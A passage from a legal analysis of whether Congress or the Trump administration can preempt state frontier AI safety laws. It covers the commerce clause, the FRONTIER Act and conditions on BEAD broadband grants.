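If Congress passed a similar act for AI, Illinois could exempt local developers from its yearly audit without violating the Commerce Clause, but it would still have to comply with the rest of the Constitution. In Metropolitan Life v. Ward (1985), the Court held that under the Equal Protection Clause, Alabama could not justify a higher tax on out-of-state insurers as a way to promote local ones, despite Congress's consent under the Commerce Clause. Consent would also not defeat a due process claim by the Texas oil company that does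 not share its model.

Congress has to be very clear when it consents. In South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke (1984), Alaska sold timber from state land on condition that the buyer process it in Alaska before shipping it out. Federal policy had long imposed a similar rule on timber from federal land in Alaska, and the Ninth Circuit inferred that Congress approved of the state's rule too. The Supreme Court disagreed and required Congress's intent to be "unmistakably clear", because Alaska's legislators do not answer to the outsiders whom such a rule burdens. Every state has members in Congress, so an explicit vote there gives the outsiders' representatives a chance to object.

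A clause that merely preserves state authority is not enough to show that Congress has consented to state restrictions on interstate commerce. In New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire (1982), a federal statute provided that it would not deprive states of their "lawful authority" over exports of hydroelectric power. New Hampshire treated this as permission to keep cheap electricity for its own residents. The Court held that the statute preserved only the valid authority the state already had, which under the dormant commerce clause did not include reserving electricity for its residents.

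### Why the Senate's 99–1 vote is not consent

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate's version tied the ban to broadband grants, and its sponsors later offered to shorten it to five years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. President Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later.

The Senate's vote did not amount to congressional consent to state AI laws. The Senate cannot make law alone, the House had voted the other way, and the act that the president signed contains no provision approving those laws. A court looking for an unmistakably clear statement of consent would find none. A Vanderbilt Law School publication therefore reads too much into the vote when it calls it ironic that the dormant commerce clause might now defeat "those very state laws that Congress determined to protect."

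It is also unclear what the 99 senators were approving. A senator could object to the length of the ban, its place in a budget bill or the threat to broadband money without endorsing any particular state law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the amendment with Senator Maria Cantwell, spoke about children and entertainers. None of the three frontier acts was law yet. Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among pending bills that July, and Illinois enacted its law a year later.

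If a failed attempt at preemption counted as consent, any state could protect a discriminatory law by waiting for Congress to reject a bill that would preempt it. The dormant commerce clause would then not apply in many of the cases for which courts created it.

The vote may still help the states a little. Cantwell told the Senate that "we can't just run over good state protection laws", and a judge already inclined to be cautious could cite the vote as a reason to leave the matter to Congress. The vote also weakens Frazier's idea that courts can infer a federal policy against state AI rules without a statute, because nearly every senator refused to adopt that policy when given the chance.

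Republicans tried again within months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new preemption language. That attempt also failed, and the president signed the December 2025 order instead.

### Can Congress simply forbid state AI laws?

The commerce power almost certainly lets Congress regulate frontier developers, including one that trains a model in Texas for use only by its own engineers. It is a little less obvious that Congress can bar state rules without writing any of its own, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

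In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting. The Court explained that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. An opponent of the moratorium could argue that the rule that "no state may enforce" its AI laws is such an order.

In the same opinion, the Court discussed a 1978 law that bars states from regulating airlines' prices and routes. Although the law is worded as a command to states, the Court said it in effect gives airlines a right to operate free of those state rules. A moratorium would give AI developers a comparable right. Congress also stopped states from taxing internet access in 1998 without creating a federal tax to replace the state ones. A plain AI moratorium would therefore probably be upheld, even if it left developers with no safety rules at all.

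### The June draft

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. It said in its framework that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would have left states free to enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

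Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a more detailed plan on June 4. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would impose a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use or deploy models.

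The draft would replace the state frontier laws with similar federal duties. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes this as a plan to "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and lists other state laws, such as California's training-data law, under preemption. Roll Call points out that the draft itself makes no such distinction. The difference would matter to developers, who would still owe most of the same duties under the federalized laws. But state legislatures would lose the power to strengthen those duties in either case.

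*America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the two sponsors' article for Bloomberg Government, argues that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". That is a good argument for a federal law, because Illinois cannot easily supervise a laboratory in Texas, but a weaker one for preventing Illinois from adding to that law. The case for preventing state additions depends more on the cost of complying with many different rules, which so far seems modest for the frontier acts.

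Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". Some Republicans also disliked it. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress should pass it only with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

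### The July bill

The sponsors narrowed the clause before introducing the bill on July 23. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting concerned with catastrophic risk or safety incidents. In return, developers above certain spending and revenue thresholds would have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

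The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has such a power, and a state that claimed it over laboratories elsewhere would face the objections that OpenAI can raise against Florida. Because the power would be federal, a company's location would not matter.

The preemption clause leaves several questions open:

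- California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", since companies have had to follow them since January 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the sponsors probably meant any duty beyond the federal ones. Some judges give little weight to a sponsor's summary, however, and the bill could simply delete the word.
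- The ban covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, but it does not clearly cover a state-law duty to comply with a framework. A state might claim that it could still penalise a company for abandoning its safeguards.
- A state order to filter a model's training data is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. One of the bill's exceptions assumes that states may not impose training duties on developers, yet the ban itself does not say so. The June draft would clearly have barred such an order, which is the kind of rule most likely to affect customers in every state.
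- Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. The section on state laws has no delayed start, so for up to a year neither government might be able to require one.

A court could fill some of these gaps by holding that a particular state rule conflicts with the federal scheme, but it would be simpler for Congress to fix the wording. The bill's section on state laws, unlike the one in the June draft, has no expiry date, so any mistakes would last until Congress amended it.

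### Proposals for a federal minimum

Other proposals would let states go further than Congress. In a September 16 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate's leaders for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to add their own requirements. The groups also urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

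| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Coalition letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would bar | Laws specifically regulating model development | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | None that add to the federal rules |
| State laws it would keep | Rules on use and deployment, general laws, common-law claims | General laws, rules for users and deployers, child protection, state purchasing | Stronger state laws |
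| Duration of the bar | Three years | No end date | – |
| Form | Discussion draft | Bill in the House | Request to the Senate |

A federal minimum would not by itself protect state laws from challenges under the dormant commerce clause. If Congress wrote only that its act "does not preempt" stronger state rules, a developer could still argue that Illinois's audit requirement unduly burdens interstate commerce. New Hampshire's electricity rule faced a commerce clause challenge despite the federal saving clause. The FRONTIER Act's exceptions have the same limitation, because they provide only that nothing in the section affects a state's authority.

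Members who wanted to remove the doubt could add a sentence such as "A state may impose stricter safety duties on frontier developers that serve its residents, even if those duties burden interstate commerce." That would probably meet the clarity standard in South-Central Timber. It would also limit the permission to companies with customers in the state, which would avoid most of the due process problem.

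None of these proposals was close to becoming law in early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on July 23 and lists no later step. An outline for another bipartisan safety bill came out on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

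Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Smith notes that Democrats will hold both chambers from that month. This makes a broad moratorium less likely, but it does not rule out preemption, since Trahan and two other Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

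### Paying states to drop their laws

In 2025, the Senate had a procedural reason to attach a condition to a grant rather than ban state AI laws outright. Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority, but senators can block provisions that have little to do with the budget. A grant condition was more likely than an outright ban to survive such a challenge.

The grant came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 to give states $42.45 billion for high-speed internet. The Senate's version of the moratorium added $500 million that states could spend on AI infrastructure. A state that accepted any of the new money would have had to stop enforcing most of its AI laws. The sponsors said that states risked losing only the new money, but Cantwell warned that the wording also put their existing broadband grants at risk.

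The main precedent on such conditions is South Dakota v. Dole, the case about highway money and the drinking age. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, which put 5% of certain highway grants at risk, and the Supreme Court ruled against the state 7–2. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, draws five requirements from the decision:

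1. The spending serves the general welfare.
2. The state gets clear notice of the condition.
3. The condition relates to the federal interest in the program.
4. The condition does not violate another part of the Constitution.
5. The financial pressure does not amount to compulsion.

McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which signed the September letter. He was writing about the December 2025 order, but his analysis is also useful for the moratorium. One important difference is that Congress itself would have written the moratorium's condition, so a court would not have had to ask whether the existing broadband statute authorised it.

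The moratorium would have easily met the general welfare requirement. Courts defer heavily to Congress on what benefits the country, and in Dole the Court questioned whether judges should enforce this limit at all. Congress could plausibly believe that faster growth in AI would help the public, even if many people thought the moratorium unwise.

Congress also may not pay a state to violate another part of the Constitution, for example by inflicting cruel punishments. The condition would not have done that, because a state that leaves AI companies unregulated violates nobody's constitutional rights. The Court held that Congress may use grants to pursue goals it could not reach by direct command when it rejected South Dakota's argument that the Constitution reserved drinking ages to the states. The AI condition is easier to defend, because Congress could bar the state laws directly.

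### Clear notice

In Pennhurst State School v. Halderman (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities relied on a federal grant statute that listed their rights, including treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Court held that the list did not bind Pennsylvania. It said a federal grant is like a contract, so a state must know what it is agreeing to and Congress must state any condition "unambiguously".

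The moratorium's basic condition would have met this standard, because it was clear from the text that states taking the money had to pause their AI laws. Its details were less clear. The five-year version exempted some laws on subjects such as child safety, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a state could not be sure in advance whether its own law passed that test.

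Courts have rejected conditions for this kind of vagueness. In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, refused to enforce a condition on pandemic relief that barred states from using the money to offset tax cuts "directly or indirectly". Money is interchangeable, so a state could not tell which tax cuts would break the rule. A state could have made a similar argument about a child safety law under the moratorium. The moratorium would have covered SB 53 much more clearly, because that law regulates AI developers by name and fit none of the exceptions.

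The dispute over which money was at risk also raised a notice problem. States had joined BEAD years earlier, on terms that did not mention AI. If the moratorium had let the government take back those grants, it would have changed the terms after states had accepted them, the kind of surprise Pennhurst warns against. The sponsors could have avoided the problem by clearly limiting the condition to the new $500 million.

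### Relation to the program

In Dole, the connection between highways and drinking ages was fairly direct. When neighbouring states set different ages, young people drove across the border to drink and then drove home. The condition therefore served the highway program's goal of safe travel.

Broadband funding is arguably related to AI regulation because AI applications increase demand for fast connections, so state laws that hold back AI make the new networks less valuable. McGrail considers relatedness a close question for the December order. The case for the moratorium was stronger because it was partly meant to pay for AI infrastructure, and Congress could reasonably prefer to spend that money in states with fewer AI rules.

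The link to broadband funding is weaker for frontier safety laws. Requiring developers to tell California when a model deceives them does not make it harder to connect rural homes to the internet, and nobody has shown that SB 53 reduces demand for broadband. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor made a similar objection in her Dole dissent, arguing that Congress could insist on safe highways but could not use highway money to change state rules on drinking, since most drinking has nothing to do with driving.

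Her approach would probably have invalidated the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. The majority required a much weaker connection between condition and program, however, and the Supreme Court has never struck down a grant condition for lacking one. A challenger would be asking the Court to apply this limit more strictly than it has so far.

### When pressure becomes compulsion

The Supreme Court has found a grant condition coercive only once, in NFIB v. Sebelius (2012). The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and let the federal government withhold all of a state's Medicaid money if the state refused to join the expansion. Seven justices found this unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts called it "a gun to the head", because federal Medicaid money made up over 10% of an average state's budget. In Dole, South Dakota had risked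 losing less than half of 1% of its budget.

The Court did not say where between those figures a condition becomes coercive. For BEAD, West Virginia is among the states with the most to lose. McGrail puts its share of the "non-deployment" money, which states have not committed to building networks, at about 2.8% of the state's $20.4 billion budget, or roughly $570 million.

The moratorium concerned different funding, so the table includes two other scenarios. One assumes that West Virginia would have received a tenth of the new $500 million, a high share for a small state. The other assumes, as Cantwell argued, that the state could have lost its whole BEAD allocation of about $1.2 billion.

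| Money at stake | Share of one year's state budget | How often the state would lose it |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota's highway money in Dole | Under 0.5% | Every year |
| A tenth of the moratorium's new money, for West Virginia ($50 million) | About 0.25% | Once |
| West Virginia's non-deployment funds (about $570 million) | About 2.8% | Once |
| West Virginia's whole BEAD allocation (about $1.2 billion) | About 5.9% | Once |
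| Federal Medicaid money in NFIB | Over 10% | Every year |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. If West Virginia lost 10% of its budget every year, it would lose more than $10 billion over five years, about 18 times its non-deployment funds. Spread over a five-year moratorium, those funds equal only about 0.56% of each year's budget, close to the level in Dole.

The Court in NFIB was worried about more than percentages. States had built their health systems around Medicaid for decades, and Roberts thought Congress was using that dependence to push them into what was really a new program. A state that had already signed contracts for rural broadband could make a similar complaint if Congress threatened to take the money back. At 5.9%, it would have a fair argument but probably not a winning one. A state that lost only the chance to apply for new money would have almost no argument.

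Even a successful coercion claim might have left part of the moratorium in force. In NFIB the Court let the Medicaid expansion go ahead but barred the government from taking existing Medicaid money from states that declined to expand. A court could likewise have protected the older broadband grants while allowing Congress to attach the AI condition to the new $500 million.

The states that now have frontier laws would have found it harder than West Virginia to claim coercion. California's entire BEAD allocation is about $1.9 billion, or 0.6% of a yearly budget of roughly $320 billion. New York's is about $665 million, less than 0.3% of its budget. Illinois's is about $1 billion, under 2% even of its general fund, which is only part of state spending. Any of the three could have turned down the money and kept its law, though that would have hurt households waiting for broadband.

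## Withholding broadband money from states with AI laws

Five months after the Senate removed the AI condition on new broadband money, President Trump told the Commerce Department to impose a similar condition, without Congress, on about $21 billion that Congress had already set aside for broadband.

The December 2025 order directed the Secretary of Commerce to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026. Section 5(a) directed NTIA, the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, to issue a notice by the same date making states with laws on the list ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

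The White House did not define "onerous", but it required the list to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. All three frontier acts require disclosures, so the Commerce Department could list them if it thought those duties violated freedom of speech. A leaked draft of the order had criticised SB 53 by name. The final order dropped this passage, which Bullock thought reduced the likelihood of the administration targeting SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

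For other grants, the order suggests that a state could keep its money by agreeing not to enforce its AI law. Section 5(a) mentions no such agreement, so a listed state might have to repeal or amend its law to become eligible again.

### Where the $21 billion came from

In June 2023, NTIA divided most of BEAD's $42.45 billion among 56 states and territories. Many states planned to spend part of their share on building networks and part on other things, such as mapping, internet lessons, and devices for people who had none.

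Two years later, NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) changed the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program*, the stated purposes included bringing the program back in line with the statute and building networks faster. According to McGrail, NTIA dropped its preference for fibre-optic cable and the Biden-era labour and climate requirements, and let satellite and wireless companies compete for the grants. It cancelled the final plans it had approved for Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada, and made every state choose its builders again.

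NTIA also withdrew its approval for spending on anything except construction. *Understanding the New BEAD Rules*, a summary by the trade association TIA, says other uses were "under review". Because projects were cheaper and no other spending was permitted, about half of the program's budget was left over.

The order describes this money as "saved" by the administration, but the BEAD statute has no separate category for savings. When a state's construction costs less than expected, the rules Congress wrote in 2021 still apply to the rest of its allocation.

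### The missed deadline and the September notice

On March 6, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, postponed the notice because she wanted more time to review comments. The agency planned to hear again from state broadband officials the following week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The Commerce Department's list was also late, and the department did not respond to questions about the delay, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

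Roth told a House subcommittee on June 30 that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship", but that there was "no final decision" on the AI notice. She promised guidance on the remaining money "this summer". Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI", as quoted in Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

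On September 3, NTIA issued a notice allowing states to use some of the leftover money to connect homes and businesses that still lack service and were not eligible in the previous round. Some of these locations were missing from earlier maps, and others had been relying on companies that later defaulted on commitments under other programs. The notice left all other uses to "subsequent guidance", and Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) pointed out that NTIA would still have to name the states it was excluding over their AI laws.

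That guidance could take a long time. An NTIA spokesperson said the agency first wanted a better idea of what the new round would cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The round's schedule allows up to 97 days to settle the lists of eligible locations, 90 days for bidding and 90 days for NTIA's review. Neenan (2026) reported in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* that states had received their tentative lists by November 12. If each step takes the full time allowed, counting from that date, NTIA will finish its review in mid-August 2027.

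As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department is not known to have published its list, and NTIA is not known to have made any state ineligible because of an AI law.

The September notice may also have reduced the amount that listed states could lose. Fierce Network stopped calling the leftover money "non-deployment funds" because states can now use some of it for deployment. Section 5(a) requires NTIA to exclude listed states from non-deployment funds, so the order does not clearly require NTIA to exclude them from the new construction round.

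Estimates of the new round's cost vary widely. An NTIA slide deck listed about 477,000 additional locations. Connecting them would cost about $2.3 billion at the average for projects already approved, roughly $4,800 per location. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that there could be as many as a million locations, at a total cost of $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. Depending on which estimate is right, the new round would leave between $12 billion and $19 billion that an AI condition could affect.

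The delay also affects states that have no AI laws. Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that on September 30, six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, pressed the administration to explain how states could use the money.

### How the statute divides the money

Section 5(a) relies on the BEAD statute, 47 U.S.C. 1702, which is the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*. In subsection (c), Congress set each state's share with a formula. Suppose a state has 2% of the country's unserved locations, meaning homes and businesses without even basic broadband, and 2% of those in areas where building is unusually expensive. Leaving aside NTIA's administrative costs, the state would receive about $843 million:

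| Part of the allocation | How the statute sets it | This state's share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $100 million for each state | $100 million |
| High-cost areas | 10% of the program, divided by share of unserved locations in such areas | About $85 million |
| Everything else | About $32.9 billion, divided by share of all unserved locations | About $658 million |

A state's laws do not affect this calculation. But a state can get the money only if NTIA approves its proposals, so the administration could argue that Congress expected some states to receive less than their full allocation.

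Subsection (e) requires NTIA, when it reviews a proposal, to decide whether "the use of funds proposed" is permitted, is in the public interest, and serves the purposes of the broadband legislation that created BEAD. If NTIA approves a state's final proposal, it "shall make available" the rest of the state's allocation.

That last requirement became more useful to the states in August 2026, when NTIA announced that it had approved every final proposal. The proposals from California and Illinois still needed approval from another Commerce Department agency, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). A fully approved state could argue that its share of the $21 billion is the rest of its allocation and that NTIA must therefore release it now.

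NTIA could reply that it approved only construction plans. That is reasonable, since a state can spend the money only on permitted uses, but it would justify reviewing the state's new spending plans, not refusing to consider them because of an AI law.

The permitted uses are in subsection (f):

- projects in places with no broadband or slow broadband
- connections for institutions such as schools, libraries and clinics
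- data collection, mapping and planning
- internet equipment or cheaper service in apartment buildings
- programs that help people start using broadband, including affordable devices
- "any use determined necessary" by the head of NTIA "to facilitate the goals of the Program"

The last item is broad, but it lets NTIA add to the things a state may buy, not decide which states may buy them. As McGrail notes, courts also usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and the specific items here all concern internet access.

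Congress also specified when NTIA may take back money it has awarded. The grounds in subsection (g) include poor performance, wasteful or fraudulent spending, and failure to follow the rules for choosing builders. NTIA must define poor performance and misspending in advance. Having an AI law is not among the grounds, although the subsection preserves any other powers NTIA has under federal law. The same subsection requires builders to be able to comply with "all applicable Federal, State, and local laws", so Congress expected states receiving grants to have their own regulations.

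Finally, the statute requires NTIA to redistribute any money that a state doesn't use by its deadline, by formula, among other states with approved final proposals. If Texas left part of its allocation unspent, for example, New York would be entitled to a share despite having the RAISE Act, and NTIA could not give that share to states whose AI policies it preferred.

### The argument that AI drives demand for broadband

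The administration has not yet had to defend section 5(a) in court, but the order relies on the same link between AI and broadband demand that could have supported the moratorium. If a state's laws make AI applications worse or less common, a rural network there that has spent its federal grant could lose paying customers and perhaps close. On this view, more federal broadband spending in that state would not be in the public interest.

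NTIA could add that it has used its approval power for policy goals before. It attached labour and climate requirements to the grants under President Biden and removed them under President Trump. However, those requirements governed how companies built the networks BEAD funded, while SB 53 does not regulate broadband projects.

The text also weighs against the administration's reading. Subsection (e) requires NTIA to judge "the use of funds proposed". If Iowa and Illinois each proposed to spend $20 million on identical courses that teach older people to use the internet, the proposed use would be the same in both states. If NTIA then approved Iowa's proposal and rejected Illinois's because of SB 315, it would be judging Illinois's regulations rather than its use of the money.

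The words "public interest" don't remove this difficulty. In NAACP v. Federal Power Commission (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether a regulator of electricity and gas companies could rely on those words to ban employment discrimination in the industry. It held that the words take their meaning from the purposes of the statute and are not a broad licence to promote the general welfare. Congress created BEAD "to bridge the digital divide", that is, to connect people who lack good internet access.

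Even if NTIA could consider demand for broadband, it would lack evidence that the frontier acts reduce that demand. Bullock finds the connection "hard" to take seriously, and requiring developers such as OpenAI to publish safety frameworks is unlikely to make households cancel their internet service.

Withholding money from California would also be a poor way to protect demand for broadband. Frontier developers sell the same models nationwide, so if SB 53 made those models worse, networks in Nebraska would lose customers too. California would also have less money to help people get online. The condition might push the state to repeal SB 53, but it would do little for broadband unless that happened.

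McGrail objects that the argument has no limit. If NTIA may promote every application that runs on a fast network, it could also punish states for regulating cryptocurrency. Streaming video and online gambling use these networks too, so NTIA could object to state taxes on either. It could even withhold money from Texas, whose law requiring age checks on pornography sites probably discourages some internet use.

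The administration might respond that it would act only against laws that seriously threaten demand. That would be a real limit, but the frontier acts probably don't threaten demand that much. The administration would have a stronger case against a state law that banned chatbots altogether, though NTIA would still have to explain why it was judging a state's other laws rather than a spending proposal.

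### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a general phrase in an old statute, and Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar program.

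McGrail argues that section 5(a) raises the same problem, because the administration would be using general phrases in a broadband statute to influence national AI policy. He acknowledges that courts have mostly applied the doctrine to regulations, not grants. But the Supreme Court also applied it in Biden v. Nebraska (2023), when it stopped President Biden from cancelling about $430 billion of student debt. The Court rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not cover public benefits.

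The BEAD money at stake is only about a twentieth of that sum, and a state could refuse it and keep its AI law. The case for applying the doctrine therefore depends less on the $21 billion than on the condition's effect on AI regulation nationwide. That effect could be large if dozens of states gave up their laws, but smaller if the Commerce Department listed only a few.

The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium also helps the states' case. If the 2021 statute already let NTIA link broadband money to state AI laws, the moratorium's supporters would have had less need for new legislation.

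The vote is not conclusive, because the moratorium covered more laws and created new funding, and because courts are wary of inferring much from a failed proposal. But the history resembles that in West Virginia v. EPA, where the agency tried to do on its own what Congress had declined to enact.

### Clear-statement rules

A court could also rule for the states on a narrower ground, Pennhurst's clear-statement rule, which requires Congress to state grant conditions unambiguously. The BEAD statute doesn't mention AI, so a state that joined the program in 2022 could not have known that a law like SB 53 might cost it money.

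The administration's notice may not be enough, even if it gives every state fair warning before the state accepts any of the remaining funds, because the rule is meant to ensure that Congress sets the terms. McGrail writes that a state must be able to find the condition in the statute or in rules that the statute clearly authorises. The Eleventh Circuit reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 case on pandemic relief and tax cuts, holding that a Treasury regulation could not clarify a condition that Congress had left unclear.

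Subsection (i) lets NTIA issue guidance that is "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the program, such as explaining how states should map their unserved homes or run their bidding. A rule about how states regulate a different industry would go much further.

McGrail also relies on a clear-statement rule that protects traditional state powers. In Gregory v. Ashcroft (1991), the Supreme Court refused to apply a federal ban on age discrimination to Missouri's retirement age for judges, because Congress had not made it unmistakably clear that the ban covered them. Gregory fits section 5(a) less closely than Pennhurst does, because the federal ban would have overridden Missouri's rule, while a state that lost its BEAD money could still enforce its AI law.

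The states therefore have the better reading of the statute even without the major questions doctrine, and Pennhurst gives a court a well-established reason to adopt it. The administration's best chance is to keep a court from deciding the question.

### Why a court might not decide the question

States usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or beyond the agency's legal authority. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the APA. It also gave the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., exclusive jurisdiction to review them, so California could not challenge one in a San Francisco court.

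The Washington court has to uphold NTIA's decision unless it finds one of the following:

- corruption, fraud or "undue means" in obtaining the decision
- actual partiality or corruption on the part of NTIA's head
- misconduct in refusing to review the administrative record
- "any other misbehavior by which the rights of any party have been prejudiced"

The BEAD statute's list of grounds for overturning an NTIA decision does not include a simple mistake about what the statute allows. Much of the list's wording matches the Federal Arbitration Act, which limits challenges to the decisions of private arbitrators. But that act also lets a court overturn a decision if the arbitrators "exceeded their powers", a ground that Congress left out of the BEAD statute. The administration could argue that Congress deliberately protected NTIA from the claim that states would want to make.

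This would be a surprising result because, as McGrail points out, it would give NTIA sweeping power over national AI policy with almost no supervision by the courts. Congress more likely wanted to keep ordinary disputes, such as whether a county's map was accurate, from delaying construction for years. But a judge has to apply the words Congress enacted, so the states would need a way around them.

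### How states might get past the limits on review

A state could argue that an AI condition is not a decision "made under this section", because nothing in the section authorises it. If that is right, the special limits on review would not apply. This would be an ultra vires claim, a challenge to an agency for acting entirely outside its authority.

The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025), a dispute over a licence to store nuclear waste. It compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football. A challenger must show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and generally cannot bring the claim if Congress has provided another way to get review.

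A state could have trouble meeting either requirement. The BEAD statute does not expressly forbid NTIA to consider AI laws, so the state would have to rely on the statute's commands, such as the duty to "make available" the rest of an allocation after approving a final proposal. It would then have to argue that disobeying a clear command is as bad as violating a prohibition. It would also have to show that the review Congress provided is inadequate. McGrail thinks states could make this argument, because a court that may look only for corruption and misconduct has no real opportunity to decide what the statute means.

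A constitutional claim looks more promising. In Webster v. Doe (1988), a former employee of the Central Intelligence Agency said it had dismissed him because he was gay. The governing statute gave the agency's director almost complete discretion over dismissals, but the Supreme Court still allowed the constitutional claims to proceed. The Court said Congress must be very clear if it wants to prevent courts from hearing such claims. The BEAD statute does not mention constitutional claims.

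The government would probably reply that the states were presenting a statutory claim as a constitutional one. In Dalton v. Specter (1994), the Supreme Court held that an official does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding statutory authority. A state that argued only that NTIA had exceeded its powers might therefore lose.

A Pennhurst claim would avoid much of this difficulty, because the clear-notice requirement comes from the constitutional limits on federal spending. A judge would have to decide whether the BEAD statute clearly authorises a condition about AI laws, which McGrail regards as nearly the same question as whether NTIA has statutory authority. The state could therefore get a ruling on its main objection without relying on an ultra vires claim.

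States might also be able to challenge the Commerce Department's list under the APA, possibly in a federal court in their own state. The exemption from the APA covers actions that the head of NTIA takes under the BEAD statute, but the order assigns the list to the Secretary of Commerce and cites a different statute. A state would have to show that the list had legal consequences and was not just an opinion about state policy. That would be easier if NTIA's notice automatically made every listed state ineligible.

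A claim of partiality would be harder to prove. At the June hearing, Representative Nanette Barragán of California noted that the two states still awaiting approval of their proposals, California and Illinois, were among the most Democratic in the country. Roth denied holding California to a different standard, and NTIA approved both proposals two months later. A state would have a better case if NTIA excluded it while funding a Republican state with a very similar AI law.

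### Pressure without a formal condition

A lawsuit would probably be premature until the administration publishes the list or the condition. Bullock thinks section 5 could influence state legislators anyway, because even a state that expected to win might not want to wait years for its money. He quotes two commentators who predicted during the 2025 moratorium debate that California and New York could afford to ignore such a threat, while smaller conservative states could not.

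This effect is difficult to measure because a legislature can drop a bill for many reasons. Axios reported in April that the White House was also calling legislators in Republican states about AI bills it disliked. If one of those bills failed, the calls might have mattered more than the broadband money.

The threat did not stop the states that now have frontier laws. In June, ABC News reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. New York completed its act 16 days after the March deadline, and Illinois enacted its own while NTIA had not yet approved the state's plan for spending its broadband money.

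## Conditions on other federal grants and how states can contest them

The administration could also use grants other than broadband funding against state AI laws. Section 5(b) of the December 2025 order requires every federal agency, in consultation with the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may attach an AI condition to them. To get the money, a state would have to refrain from enacting an AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. A state that already had such a law could qualify by signing "a binding agreement" not to enforce it during the grant period.

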